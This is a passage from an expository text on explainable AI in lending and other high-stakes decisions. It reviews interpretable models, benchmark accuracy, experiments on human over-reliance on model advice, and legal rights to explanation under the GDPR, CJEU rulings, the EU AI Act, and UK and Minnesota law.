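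Making explanations more convincing can make them less informative. Suppose the bank asks a language model to rewrite the explanations in fluent prose. They now look plausible for 99% of right decisions and 98% of wrong ones, so a plausible explanation raises the chance that the decision is right from 85% to only 85.1%. The analyst may feel more confident than before, even though the rewritten explanations give less reason for confidence.

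These percentages are invented, but a bank could measure its own. It would ask staff to judge explanations of past decisions whose outcomes are known, without telling them the outcomes, and count how often the explanations looked plausible for right decisions and for wrong ones. Without such a count, the bank doesn't know whether a plausible explanation is evidence that a decision is right.

### Interpretable models as an alternative

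Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should avoid the problem of faithfulness by building interpretable models, which don't need post-hoc explanations. In Rudin's view, any explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and users who can't tell when it is wrong have no basis for trusting either the explanation or the model.

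The argument is strongest against methods such as LIME, which explain a model by building a simpler imitation of it, and weaker against partial descriptions. A statement such as "You would have been approved with £5,000 less debt" can be completely true of a model without being a substitute for it. Distrusting the explanations also doesn't require distrusting the model. If tests have established that a model is right 85% of the time, bad explanations don't change that figure.

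Rudin's other arguments concern how people use models. COMPAS, a commercial score used in US courts to predict rearrest, needs more than 130 inputs. If each input independently has a 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of defendants' forms will contain at least one error. Rudin reports that a three-rule model that uses only age and number of past crimes is equally accurate. Judges are also supposed to combine the COMPAS score with the seriousness of the current charge, which the score leaves out. Many judges may not know this, but anyone could see such an omission in a readable model.

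An interpretable model meets premise 1 by construction, and a small one also helps with premise 2. But an interpretable model can still fail premise 4. A readable scorecard would refuse the applicant whose credit record contains a mistake, just as a black box would, and for the same sensible-looking reason.

Interpretable models are also not always available. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, still prefer them where feasible, but accept that nobody knows how to build interpretable versions of many modern models, including language models. Post-hoc methods are often the only way to study these models. For example, a lender can follow Rudin's advice for its credit model but not for the language model that summarises applicants' letters.

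### The cost in accuracy

Rudin argues that an interpretable model need not be less accurate. On structured data with meaningful features, such as loan records, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm would have.

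Later comparisons support a weaker version of this claim. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) describes *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) as strong evidence against the trade-off. However, the 2024 study focused on one family of readable models, which includes explainable boosting machines (EBMs). Billa and colleagues tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs were among the best at predicting numerical outcomes, but no method was consistently best at classification, which includes predicting default. A dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which method would perform best.

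The choice of interpretable model can matter more than the choice between interpretable models and black boxes. *XNNTab* (2025) compared models on seven datasets using a score with a maximum of 1. Logistic regression scored almost as well as the boosted-tree model XGBoost on one dataset (0.701 against 0.716) but far worse on another (0.358 against 0.974), where a decision tree scored 0.932. A developer who tried only logistic regression on the second dataset would have greatly overestimated how much performance is lost by using an interpretable model.

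Results from a public benchmark with 51 datasets, introduced in *TabArena* (2025), include both EBMs and the latest black boxes. It ranks methods by Elo, the rating system used in chess, with a basic random forest fixed at 1,000. The difference between two ratings gives the chance that one method will beat the other on a dataset, as *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026) explains. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, reproduce the leaderboard from October 2026, which covers 99 methods:

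| Method | Interpretable | Elo | Average gap to the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, tuned | Yes | 949 | 34.6% |
| EBM, tuned | Yes | 1,220 | 21.2% |
| XGBoost, tuned | No | 1,336 | 18.1% |
| Kumo-Tabular | No | 1,957 | 4.4% |

The ratings imply that XGBoost would beat the EBM on about 66% of datasets, and that Kumo-Tabular would beat it on about 99%. But Elo doesn't measure how large the wins are. The last column is more useful to a lender because it shows how much lower the best method's error was, averaged across datasets. These averages suggest that XGBoost's error is about 4% lower than the EBM's, and Kumo-Tabular's about 18% lower. If an EBM scored 0.800 on the scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, XGBoost would score roughly 0.808 and Kumo-Tabular 0.835, though the real differences vary between datasets.

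EBMs also do relatively better at classification, the kind of task a lender has, than at predicting numerical outcomes. On the 13 datasets with numerical outcomes, the tuned EBM had an average rank of 68.7 and tuned XGBoost 42.8, where lower is better. On the 38 classification datasets, the published averages imply a rank of about 55 for the EBM, against 47.5 for XGBoost.

Rudin's claim therefore holds up fairly well against boosted trees, the black boxes that many lenders use. It holds up less well against Kumo-Tabular and other tabular foundation models, which are large networks trained in advance on many tables. These models take a lender's past cases as examples and make predictions without further training. In the benchmark's first leaderboard, from June 2025, a tuned combination of LightGBM boosted-tree models came third. By October 2026 it was 25th, mostly behind foundation models.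 The accuracy a lender gives up by choosing an interpretable model has therefore grown considerably.

The benchmark doesn't show that a lender should give up interpretability for the extra accuracy. Its datasets are fixed, so it leaves out the kind of improvement that Rudin's team made by reading their models and correcting the data. It also reports an average, which may differ from the accuracy a lender would lose on its own data by using an interpretable model. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) observes that additive models such as EBMs miss complex interactions but remain competitive, particularly on small datasets. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a simple model, adding complexity gradually and measuring the gain at each step, so a lender that does this will know how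 much accuracy it gives up by keeping a simpler model.

### Trust in a reliable process

Others argue that proven accuracy can be enough to justify trust. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they had good reason to, because it relieved patients' pain. When causes are only partly understood, a careful test may be better evidence than a persuasive theory. On this view, an institution should establish that a model is accurate for a specific task, approve it only for that task, and not reject it for being opaque.

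Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, develop a similar view, which they call computational reliabilism. A user is justified in believing a model's result if a process that usually gives trustworthy results produced it. They list four indicators of reliability:

- Verification and validation compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
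- Robustness analysis checks whether a result reflects core features of the model or an accident of how its developers built it.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful uses shows how similar systems have performed.
- Expert knowledge covers specialists' judgements of the system and its results.

They also argue that explanations can't replace these indicators, because an explanation method is itself software that most users can't follow. Somebody who doubts the model has the same reason to doubt the explainer, and a second explainer would raise the same doubt. This argument is too strong for simple cases, since a validator can check SHAP's values for a two-feature model by hand. But for larger models, the validator has to test the explainer, for example by deleting features. Trust in the explainer then rests on its reliability, so the argument is partly right.

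In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) reply that a reliable model can become unreliable. They imagine a model that correctly predicts more severe cancer in an area with a toxic factory. If the factory closes, the model may keep overestimating the danger for years, and any unnecessary operations that result are hard to detect afterwards. A lender also has trouble detecting mistaken refusals, because it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It could reduce the problem by approving a small random sample of the people its model would refuse, but some of them would probably default.

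Reliability on past cases supports trust in a new case only if the cases are similar. A lender that tested its model on salaried borrowers has little evidence about self-employed ones, however well the model performed. Jacovi and colleagues therefore describe extrinsic trust as trust in the evaluation. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma answer some of these worries by treating trust as a matter of degree, and they accept estimates of a model's uncertainty as a further indicator. Because these estimates can differ from case to case, they help in judging a single decision rather than only the model as a whole.

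Ferrario and Loi (2022) hold that people who trust a system feel less need to monitor it while they use it. But a bank's staff can reasonably accept individual decisions without checking each one only if somebody keeps monitoring the model's overall performance. A bank that stopped monitoring because it trusted the model would gradually lose the evidence for that trust.

### Contesting decisions and finding faults

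Even if a model's reliability justifies believing its result, it may not justify acting on that result. Durán and Jongsma accept this limit. A lender could be right about an applicant's risk of default and still need to defend the level of risk at which it refuses loans.

A model can also contain such value judgements without anybody noticing. Véliz and colleagues point out that a treatment recommendation may depend on assumptions about how much pain is worth bearing for a longer life. If the model is opaque, doctor and patient can't easily find those assumptions and question them. They also ask, without answering, whether transparency might protect people from trusting a system too much.

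An explanation can be useful to someone who has no reason to trust the decision, such as the applicant whose file contained another person's missed payments. The explanation didn't help the officer, who had no way of knowing that the record was false, but the applicant would recognize the error immediately. Premise 4 therefore depends on the reader's knowledge as well as on the explanation, and a lender will catch more errors if it shows applicants the reasons for its decisions.

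To correct errors in the data behind a lending decision, the applicant needs to know which facts counted against them, and the lender needs to rerun the model with the corrected facts. Neither step requires a complete account of the model. A list of the data used would help with some errors even without SHAP values, although an applicant could miss the important item in a long list.

Explanations can also help developers find faults in a model without being reliable enough to justify trusting it, because developers can test any suspicion an explanation raises. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 53% of respondents used explanations for debugging, and 76% found them at least moderately helpful, though these figures rely on respondents' own judgements.

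Finding no faults in a model's explanations is much weaker evidence than finding one, because a validator who reads only a handful learns very little about the model's rarer faults. Suppose a model relies on a forbidden feature in 5% of cases, and every explanation of those cases would reveal it. A validator who reads ten random explanations has only a 40% chance of seeing one of them. The validator would have to read 59 to raise the chance to 95%, and more if some of the explanations were unfaithful.

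## Whether explanations help people rely on models correctly

A bank can calculate how much a plausible explanation should change an employee's confidence, but it needs an experiment to learn what employees do after reading one. Few researchers run such experiments. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 59% of respondents used explanations partly to enhance trust, but only 12% had evaluated them with a user study. The same team used a language model to check 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found user studies in 11%.

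### How researchers measure reliance

In a typical experiment, participants make a series of decisions with advice from a model, and the researchers know the right answers. Some participants also see explanations. Over-reliance, written O below, is the share of the model's wrong advice that people accept. Under-reliance, U, is the share of its right advice that they reject. If the decisions are yes-or-no and the model's own accuracy is a, then

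team accuracy = a × (1 − U) + (1 − a) × (1 − O)

Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 applications with a model that is right about 80 of them:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted, out of 80 | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong advice rejected, out of 20 | 10 | 6 |
| Correct decisions | 82 | 82 |

Accuracy is the same in both columns, but over-reliance rises from 50% to 70%, which a study that reported only accuracy would not show. The increase could matter a great deal to a lender if most of the model's errors involved one group, such as self-employed applicants.

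Researchers also need to know how well people and the model do separately. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed earlier experiments in which explanations had seemed to help. In one, people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. They were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with an AI that gave explanations, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. When a model is this much better than its users, almost anything that makes them agree with it more often, even a meaningless explanation, will raise their accuracy.

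Many studies also ask participants how much they trust the model or how confident they feel. Stated trust is easy to collect, but it can rise while decisions stay the same or get worse.

### More agreement without better decisions

Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that each had a chance to correct the other. They recruited 1,626 people who do small paid tasks online. Some judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and others answered questions from the US law school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the law school questions. Each version of the experiment had about 100 participants after screening.

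On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer reached 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either, and highlights chosen by a person did no better than those chosen by LIME.

Explanations had two opposite effects that the totals don't show. On beer reviews and law school questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest this was because most people could spot the AI's mistakes about books without help, and so learned to rely on it less.

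A similar problem occurs with an interpretable model, so unfaithful explanations can't be the only cause. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments in which 3,800 laypeople estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions. The model used either two or eight features, and some participants could see the weight it gave each feature while others saw a black box.

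People who saw the weights of a two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict, so they understood it. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black-box model. On ordinary apartments, participants would have been more accurate if they had copied the model.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction was much too high. In three of the four experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this error less than people who couldn't, even though the $350,000 figure was on their screens. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout.

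People's stated confidence in a model was a poor predictor of how closely they followed it. In the first experiment, people who saw the simple model's weights were 0.25 points more confident in its predictions, on a five-point scale, than those who saw the eight-feature black box, but they did not follow it more closely. The second experiment found no significant difference in confidence.

### Data scientists reading SHAP charts

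Professionals can misread explanations too. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company. Each received a dataset on people's incomes, a trained model, and either SHAP or an explainable boosting machine (EBM) from InterpretML. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they had changed the ages of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which caused a suspicious spike in the chart for age.

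Four of the 11 participants noticed the problem with age. Only one noticed that three job categories were the same category under different names. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts 5.6 out of 7. One said of the spike at age 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it no less ready for use. About two-thirds of all respondents rated the model favourably for deployment. More experienced data scientists were less inclined to accept the altered charts.

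People who used the EBM read its charts more accurately and with less mental effort than people who used SHAP. This supports using interpretable models where possible, but the EBM's users were no more likely to express suspicions about the data or the model.

### The 2026 audit of Shapley explanations

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested whether Shapley values improve individual decisions. Their April 2026 study had 37 participants, including five professional fraud analysts. About half rated their knowledge of machine learning as high. The participants reviewed cases from five datasets covering maternal health, income, two kinds of credit and real card payments. The predictions came from logistic regression and boosted-tree models.

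For each case, a participant saw the model's risk score and usually a bar chart of the four largest Shapley values, with a short written reason for each. The participant then decided whether the case was a risk and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation. The researchers compared eight versions of Shapley values that differed only in how they represented absent features. For comparison, some reviews had no explanation.

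The table gives odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. Accuracy and confidence are relative to reviews without an explanation, and clarity is relative to the average for all participants.

| How the software replaced absent features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| With zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| With the feature's average | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| With random values from a fixed range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
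| With values from whole background cases | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| With values drawn separately for each feature | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| With values from similar cases, keeping correlations | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| With values from counterfactual cases | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| With values from cases that had chosen model outputs | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

None of the eight versions changed accuracy significantly, and none shortened the median review time. The versions that showed the feature's average, similar cases or counterfactual cases raised reviewers' confidence the most, but all three left accuracy almost unchanged.

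The accuracy estimates are imprecise. For the version with the highest accuracy, the standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.7, so a moderate benefit is still possible. The researchers warn of automation bias, a tendency to defer to software, but they infer this risk from the gap between confidence and accuracy and did not measure how often people accepted a wrong score. Reviewers were much less likely to be right when the model's score was badly wrong. They may have been following the score, but these cases may also have been harder for people.

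The five professional analysts were about 12% faster on a typical case than the other participants, but not significantly more accurate. Five is too few to show much about how professionals differ from other people.

The audit also compared people's ratings with automatic tests of the explanations. Replacing absent features with zero gave the best score on a deletion test but the lowest clarity rating. Explanations that concentrated on fewer features were associated with lower confidence, although designers often assume that shorter explanations are easier to use. A bank therefore has to test faithfulness and clarity separately, because a good faithfulness score isn't evidence that its staff will find an explanation clear.

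### Pooled results

Meta-analyses combine many experiments by converting their results to a common scale. One such scale is Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.5 means the average person in one group did better than about 69% of the other group.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). The combination did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

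The same three researchers repeated the exercise for generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read the studies, and pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers as of October 2026. The pattern was the same:

| Comparison | 2024, mostly older AI | 2026, generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

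The second comparison for 2026 uses only 54 experiments because most studies did not test the AI alone. Humans checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

In the 2026 analysis, the gain over people working alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). Because the comparison is with people who had no AI, an explanation that makes users accept more of the AI's advice will increase this gain if the AI is better than they are, even when they also accept more of its errors. The result is therefore compatible with what Bansal and colleagues found. It is also exploratory, since studies with explanations may differ from those without in other ways, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons.

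### Why the results conflict

In some experiments, explanations do reduce over-reliance. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit of being right. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, many people will do neither and accept the advice.

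In five studies, 731 crowd workers had to choose the correct exit from a maze. A simulated AI suggested one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. It explained each suggestion by highlighting a route to that exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

On small and medium mazes, the highlighted route did not clearly change over-reliance. On the largest mazes, it reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy, because following a coloured line is much easier than solving a large maze. A written list of directions, such as "left, up, right", contained the same information but did not reduce over-reliance. In another version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. With so few people, the true rate may be above zero.

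The effort needed to check a model's answer explains many of the disappointing results in other studies. Highlighting words in a beer review doesn't save much effort, since a careful person still has to read the review. An argument for one answer to a law school question takes about as much thought to assess as the question itself.

Unlike most explanations, the maze explanation also let people verify the answer. A route that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is correct. A SHAP chart can show that missed payments raised an applicant's predicted risk, but not whether the applicant will repay. A language model's sources have some of the same advantage because readers can open and check them, which may be why they reduced reliance on wrong answers in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. The mazes were also an unusually favourable test because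 every wrong answer came with a visibly faulty explanation.

Expertise helps when it lets a person recognise the model's errors, as most people could with the book reviews. Knowing how models work is a different skill. Kaur and colleagues observed data scientists who knew machine learning, but most of them were unfamiliar with the income data. A loan officer may know borrowers well but know little about SHAP.

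Most of the evidence comes from people with neither kind of expertise. Of the individual experiments described here, only the study of data scientists and the 2026 audit are known to have included professionals, and the audit had only five. In the 2026 meta-analysis, crowd workers benefited less from AI than other participants, so a bank's staff may do better than these experiments suggest. Experiments with clinicians test the effect of expertise more directly.

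### Designs that reduce over-reliance

People often miss an error even when an explanation makes it easy to see. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 crowd workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested a replacement and listed the ingredients it had recognised. A quarter of the time, it failed to recognise the most important ingredient. Participants could have noticed this by comparing the list with the photograph, but those who saw a standard explanation accepted the AI's wrong choice of ingredient 64% of the time.

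The researchers tried three ways of making people think first. Some participants had to choose an answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and others had to click a button to see it. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance to 48%, with no significant differences between them. The table shows how often people identified the right ingredient to replace:

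| | No AI | Standard explanations | Thinking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Thinking first more than tripled accuracy when the AI was wrong, but it barely changed accuracy overall. The averages imply that when the AI was right, accuracy fell from about 72% to 67%. People who think for themselves will sometimes reject good advice, so this design suits decisions where accepting a wrong recommendation is especially harmful.

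Participants also found these designs more complex. People who reported more trust in the AI did worse when it was wrong, so a bank that chose its software by asking staff which version they trusted most could easily pick the wrong one. On the full task, which included choosing a good replacement, the designs significantly improved performance when the AI was wrong only for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

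Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues got a similar result when they asked people to estimate every apartment's price before seeing the model. People who could see the model's weights corrected its large errors just as well as people who couldn't. In another experiment, a message warned some participants that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These participants corrected the model's errors more than those who weren't warned, and seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference. A lender could produce such warnings by comparing each application with the model's training data, without explaining the prediction.

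Making people doubt the AI is less useful if they don't know the right answer. Bansal and colleagues tested a design that explained one answer when the AI's confidence was high and the two most likely answers when it was low. People agreed with the AI less often when its confidence was low, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

Incentives also affect how carefully people check a model's advice. When Vasconcelos and colleagues paid participants 50 cents for each correct maze instead of one cent, over-reliance fell. A bank that judges its reviewers mainly by how many cases they close gives them a reason to accept the model's advice unchecked.

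## Legal rights to an explanation

A bank's reviewer often can't tell that the record behind a refusal is wrong, but the applicant may recognise the mistake at once. In the EU, the UK and some US states, people can demand reasons for certain automated decisions in any sector. Lenders and makers of medical devices also have sector-specific duties.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a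 contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people see the data an organisation holds about them. If a decision falls under Article 22, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, notes that opinions differed on whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. An introductory passage mentions such a right, but such passages aren't binding by themselves. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has since answered much of the question in two rulings.

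### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA for her data and for the deletion of entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its methods in broad terms, but it refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

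In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the score plays a determining role in whether the person gets credit. It relied on a German court's finding that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. SCHUFA, the credit agency, argued that it made no decision. On that view, OQ, the loan applicant, could have been left without an explanation, because the agency would not owe one and the bank generally couldn't give one without knowing how the agency had calculated the score.

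The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle. A scoring agency in SCHUFA's position therefore needs one of the three exceptions even if nobody complains.

The ruling sets no threshold for how often a bank must follow a score before the score counts as the decision. If a bank's officers weigh other evidence and regularly lend to people with low scores, the bank has a good argument that the officers make the decisions. The argument is much weaker if they accept nearly every recommendation, as many participants did in the experiments on over-reliance.

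### Dun & Bradstreet: what the explanation must contain

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing too low. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit standing, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

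An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not given CK enough of an explanation. The company provided nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, declined to act. CK went back to court, where an expert listed the minimum information she should receive. The list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted CK to receive a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

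In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU confirmed that people have "a genuine right to an explanation", but required something simpler than the expert's list. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The complexity of a company's model doesn't excuse it from this duty. The CJEU suggested that the Austrian court might accept a statement of how far the result would have changed with different personal data, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

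The words "actually applied" in effect make faithfulness a legal requirement. "Equal weighting" is easy to understand, but it doesn't explain why CK was refused a €10 contract despite a very good score. If the Austrian court found that the real assessment differed from the score CK received, Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain the difference.

Trade secrets can limit what the person receives, but the company can't decide for itself to withhold the information. It must give the material it wants to protect to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The authority or court could also check the company's explanation against the formula, which an applicant with only a one-page letter can't do.

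### Three duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems or have them developed, from deployers, which use them. If a lender buys a credit model from a software company, the company is the provider and the lender is the deployer. The strictest rules apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including personal credit scoring, recruitment and decisions on public benefits. Annex I covers AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

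| Article | Who owes the duty | Who benefits | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Deployer | A system transparent enough to interpret and use properly, with instructions | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 14 | Provider, through the system's design | The people who oversee the system | Means to understand its limits, interpret its output and override it | The same dates as Article 13 |
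| 86 | Deployer | The person affected | Clear and meaningful explanations of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, for Annex III uses |

Article 13 concerns what deployers need to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 13*). It doesn't entitle a refused applicant to anything. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but the experiments suggest that telling them how a model works won't be enough to prevent it.

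The applicant's own right to an explanation is in Article 86 of the EU AI Act. It covers decisions based on a high-risk system's output, according to the European Commission's online copy (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*), so it can apply even when a human makes the final decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the applicant considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right doesn't extend to systems that manage critical infrastructure. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* lists road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity as examples.

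Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The GDPR therefore takes precedence for fully automated decisions and for scores that largely determine the outcome. Article 86 should matter most when a model influences an official or loan officer who still makes a real choice.

### Which parts of the AI Act apply now

In July 2026 the EU postponed many duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved the date for Articles 13 and 14 from August 2026 to December 2027 for Annex III uses. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general start date is still 2 August 2026, and Holistic AI's *Article 113* does not list Article 86 among the exceptions to that date.

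Article 86 formally already applies in December 2026, but its status in practice is unclear. It depends on the term "high-risk AI system", and the rules for classifying such systems don't apply to Annex III uses until December 2027. A second provision may delay it further. The Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before December 2027 only if their design changes significantly from then on. Read literally, this could exempt a private company's existing system from Article 86 for as long as the company makes no significant design changes. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

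A person refused today would therefore do better to rely on the GDPR if they can. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC asks for official guidelines on Article 86. It wants companies to explain decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse one. It also argues that an explanation should help people spot breaches of the Act, such as biased data or missing human oversight, so that they can complain to a regulator. That would make the right more useful, but the wording of Article 86 doesn't clearly require it. A lender could describe the model's role and the main elements of a refusal without mentioning how the model was validated.

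### The UK and Minnesota

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, in force since February 2026. Organisations can now make significant decisions by computer alone in more circumstances, although tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health information. A decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it.

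In return, the organisation must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. People in the UK can still ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. UK courts may take the two CJEU rulings into account when interpreting that phrase, but don't have to follow them.

The United States has no general equivalent, but some states have passed their own laws. Minnesota's Consumer Data Privacy Act, in force since July 2025, comes unusually close to requiring a counterfactual explanation. When profiling (the automated evaluation of personal data) contributes to a significant decision about a person, they can question the result, learn the reason for it and, if feasible, learn what they could have done to get a different decision and what they could do in future. They can also review the data and, if it was inaccurate,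 have it corrected and the decision reconsidered.

The Minnesota law has large gaps. It exempts government bodies and most banks, and it doesn't protect people as employees or job applicants. Many of the people who most need an explanation have to seek one under other laws.

### Whether a SHAP chart would be enough

None of these rules requires SHAP or any other particular method. A chart could supply part of what most of them demand:

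| Duty | Output that would probably satisfy it | What a SHAP chart alone leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15 | A plain account of the data used, how it led to the result, and what would have changed the result | A plain account, and the changes that would have mattered |
| AI Act Article 13 | Instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy, limits and output | Almost everything except help with reading one output |
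| AI Act Article 14 | Training and controls that let a person question and override the system | The controls, and any warning that the model is wrong |
| AI Act Article 86 | The model's role and the main elements of the whole decision | The lender's own rules and any human judgement |
| UK safeguards | Information about the decision and a working way to challenge it | The challenge procedure |
| Minnesota | The reason, the data and, if feasible, the actions that would change the result | The actions |

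The omissions could mislead the applicant with missed payments and high debt. With the ten-person background, the chart would rank missed payments first, so the applicant would probably conclude that they should fix those, although only reducing the debt would secure the loan. The chart also would not show the lender's cutoff.

A better letter would give the two facts, the estimated risk and the cutoff, and state what the model would have predicted without each problem. The lender can produce all of this without SHAP by running the model twice more. If the lender regards the cutoff as a trade secret, an EU authority or court can decide whether the applicant may see it.

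SHAP is more useful to the lender's own staff. The aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, an engineering guide to the AI Act, links explainability techniques to several parts of Article 13. A provider could reasonably include SHAP charts with its system if it also uses the instructions to state the background data and to warn that a chart doesn't show whether a prediction is correct.

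### What people could contest

In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care to give disabled people on Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. Nurses had previously used their own judgement. Many people lost hours of care, and some sued in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. Once their lawyers could examine how the system worked, they found errors that no beneficiary could have seen from the number of hours awarded. One version of the software ignored diabetes-related problems, and the system didn't account properly for cerebral palsy.

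With that information, people could contest the rule itself as well as the facts in their own files. Knowing how the algorithm worked helped them show that it was wrong, but the state court struck the system down in 2018 because the department had not given the public proper notice of the change.

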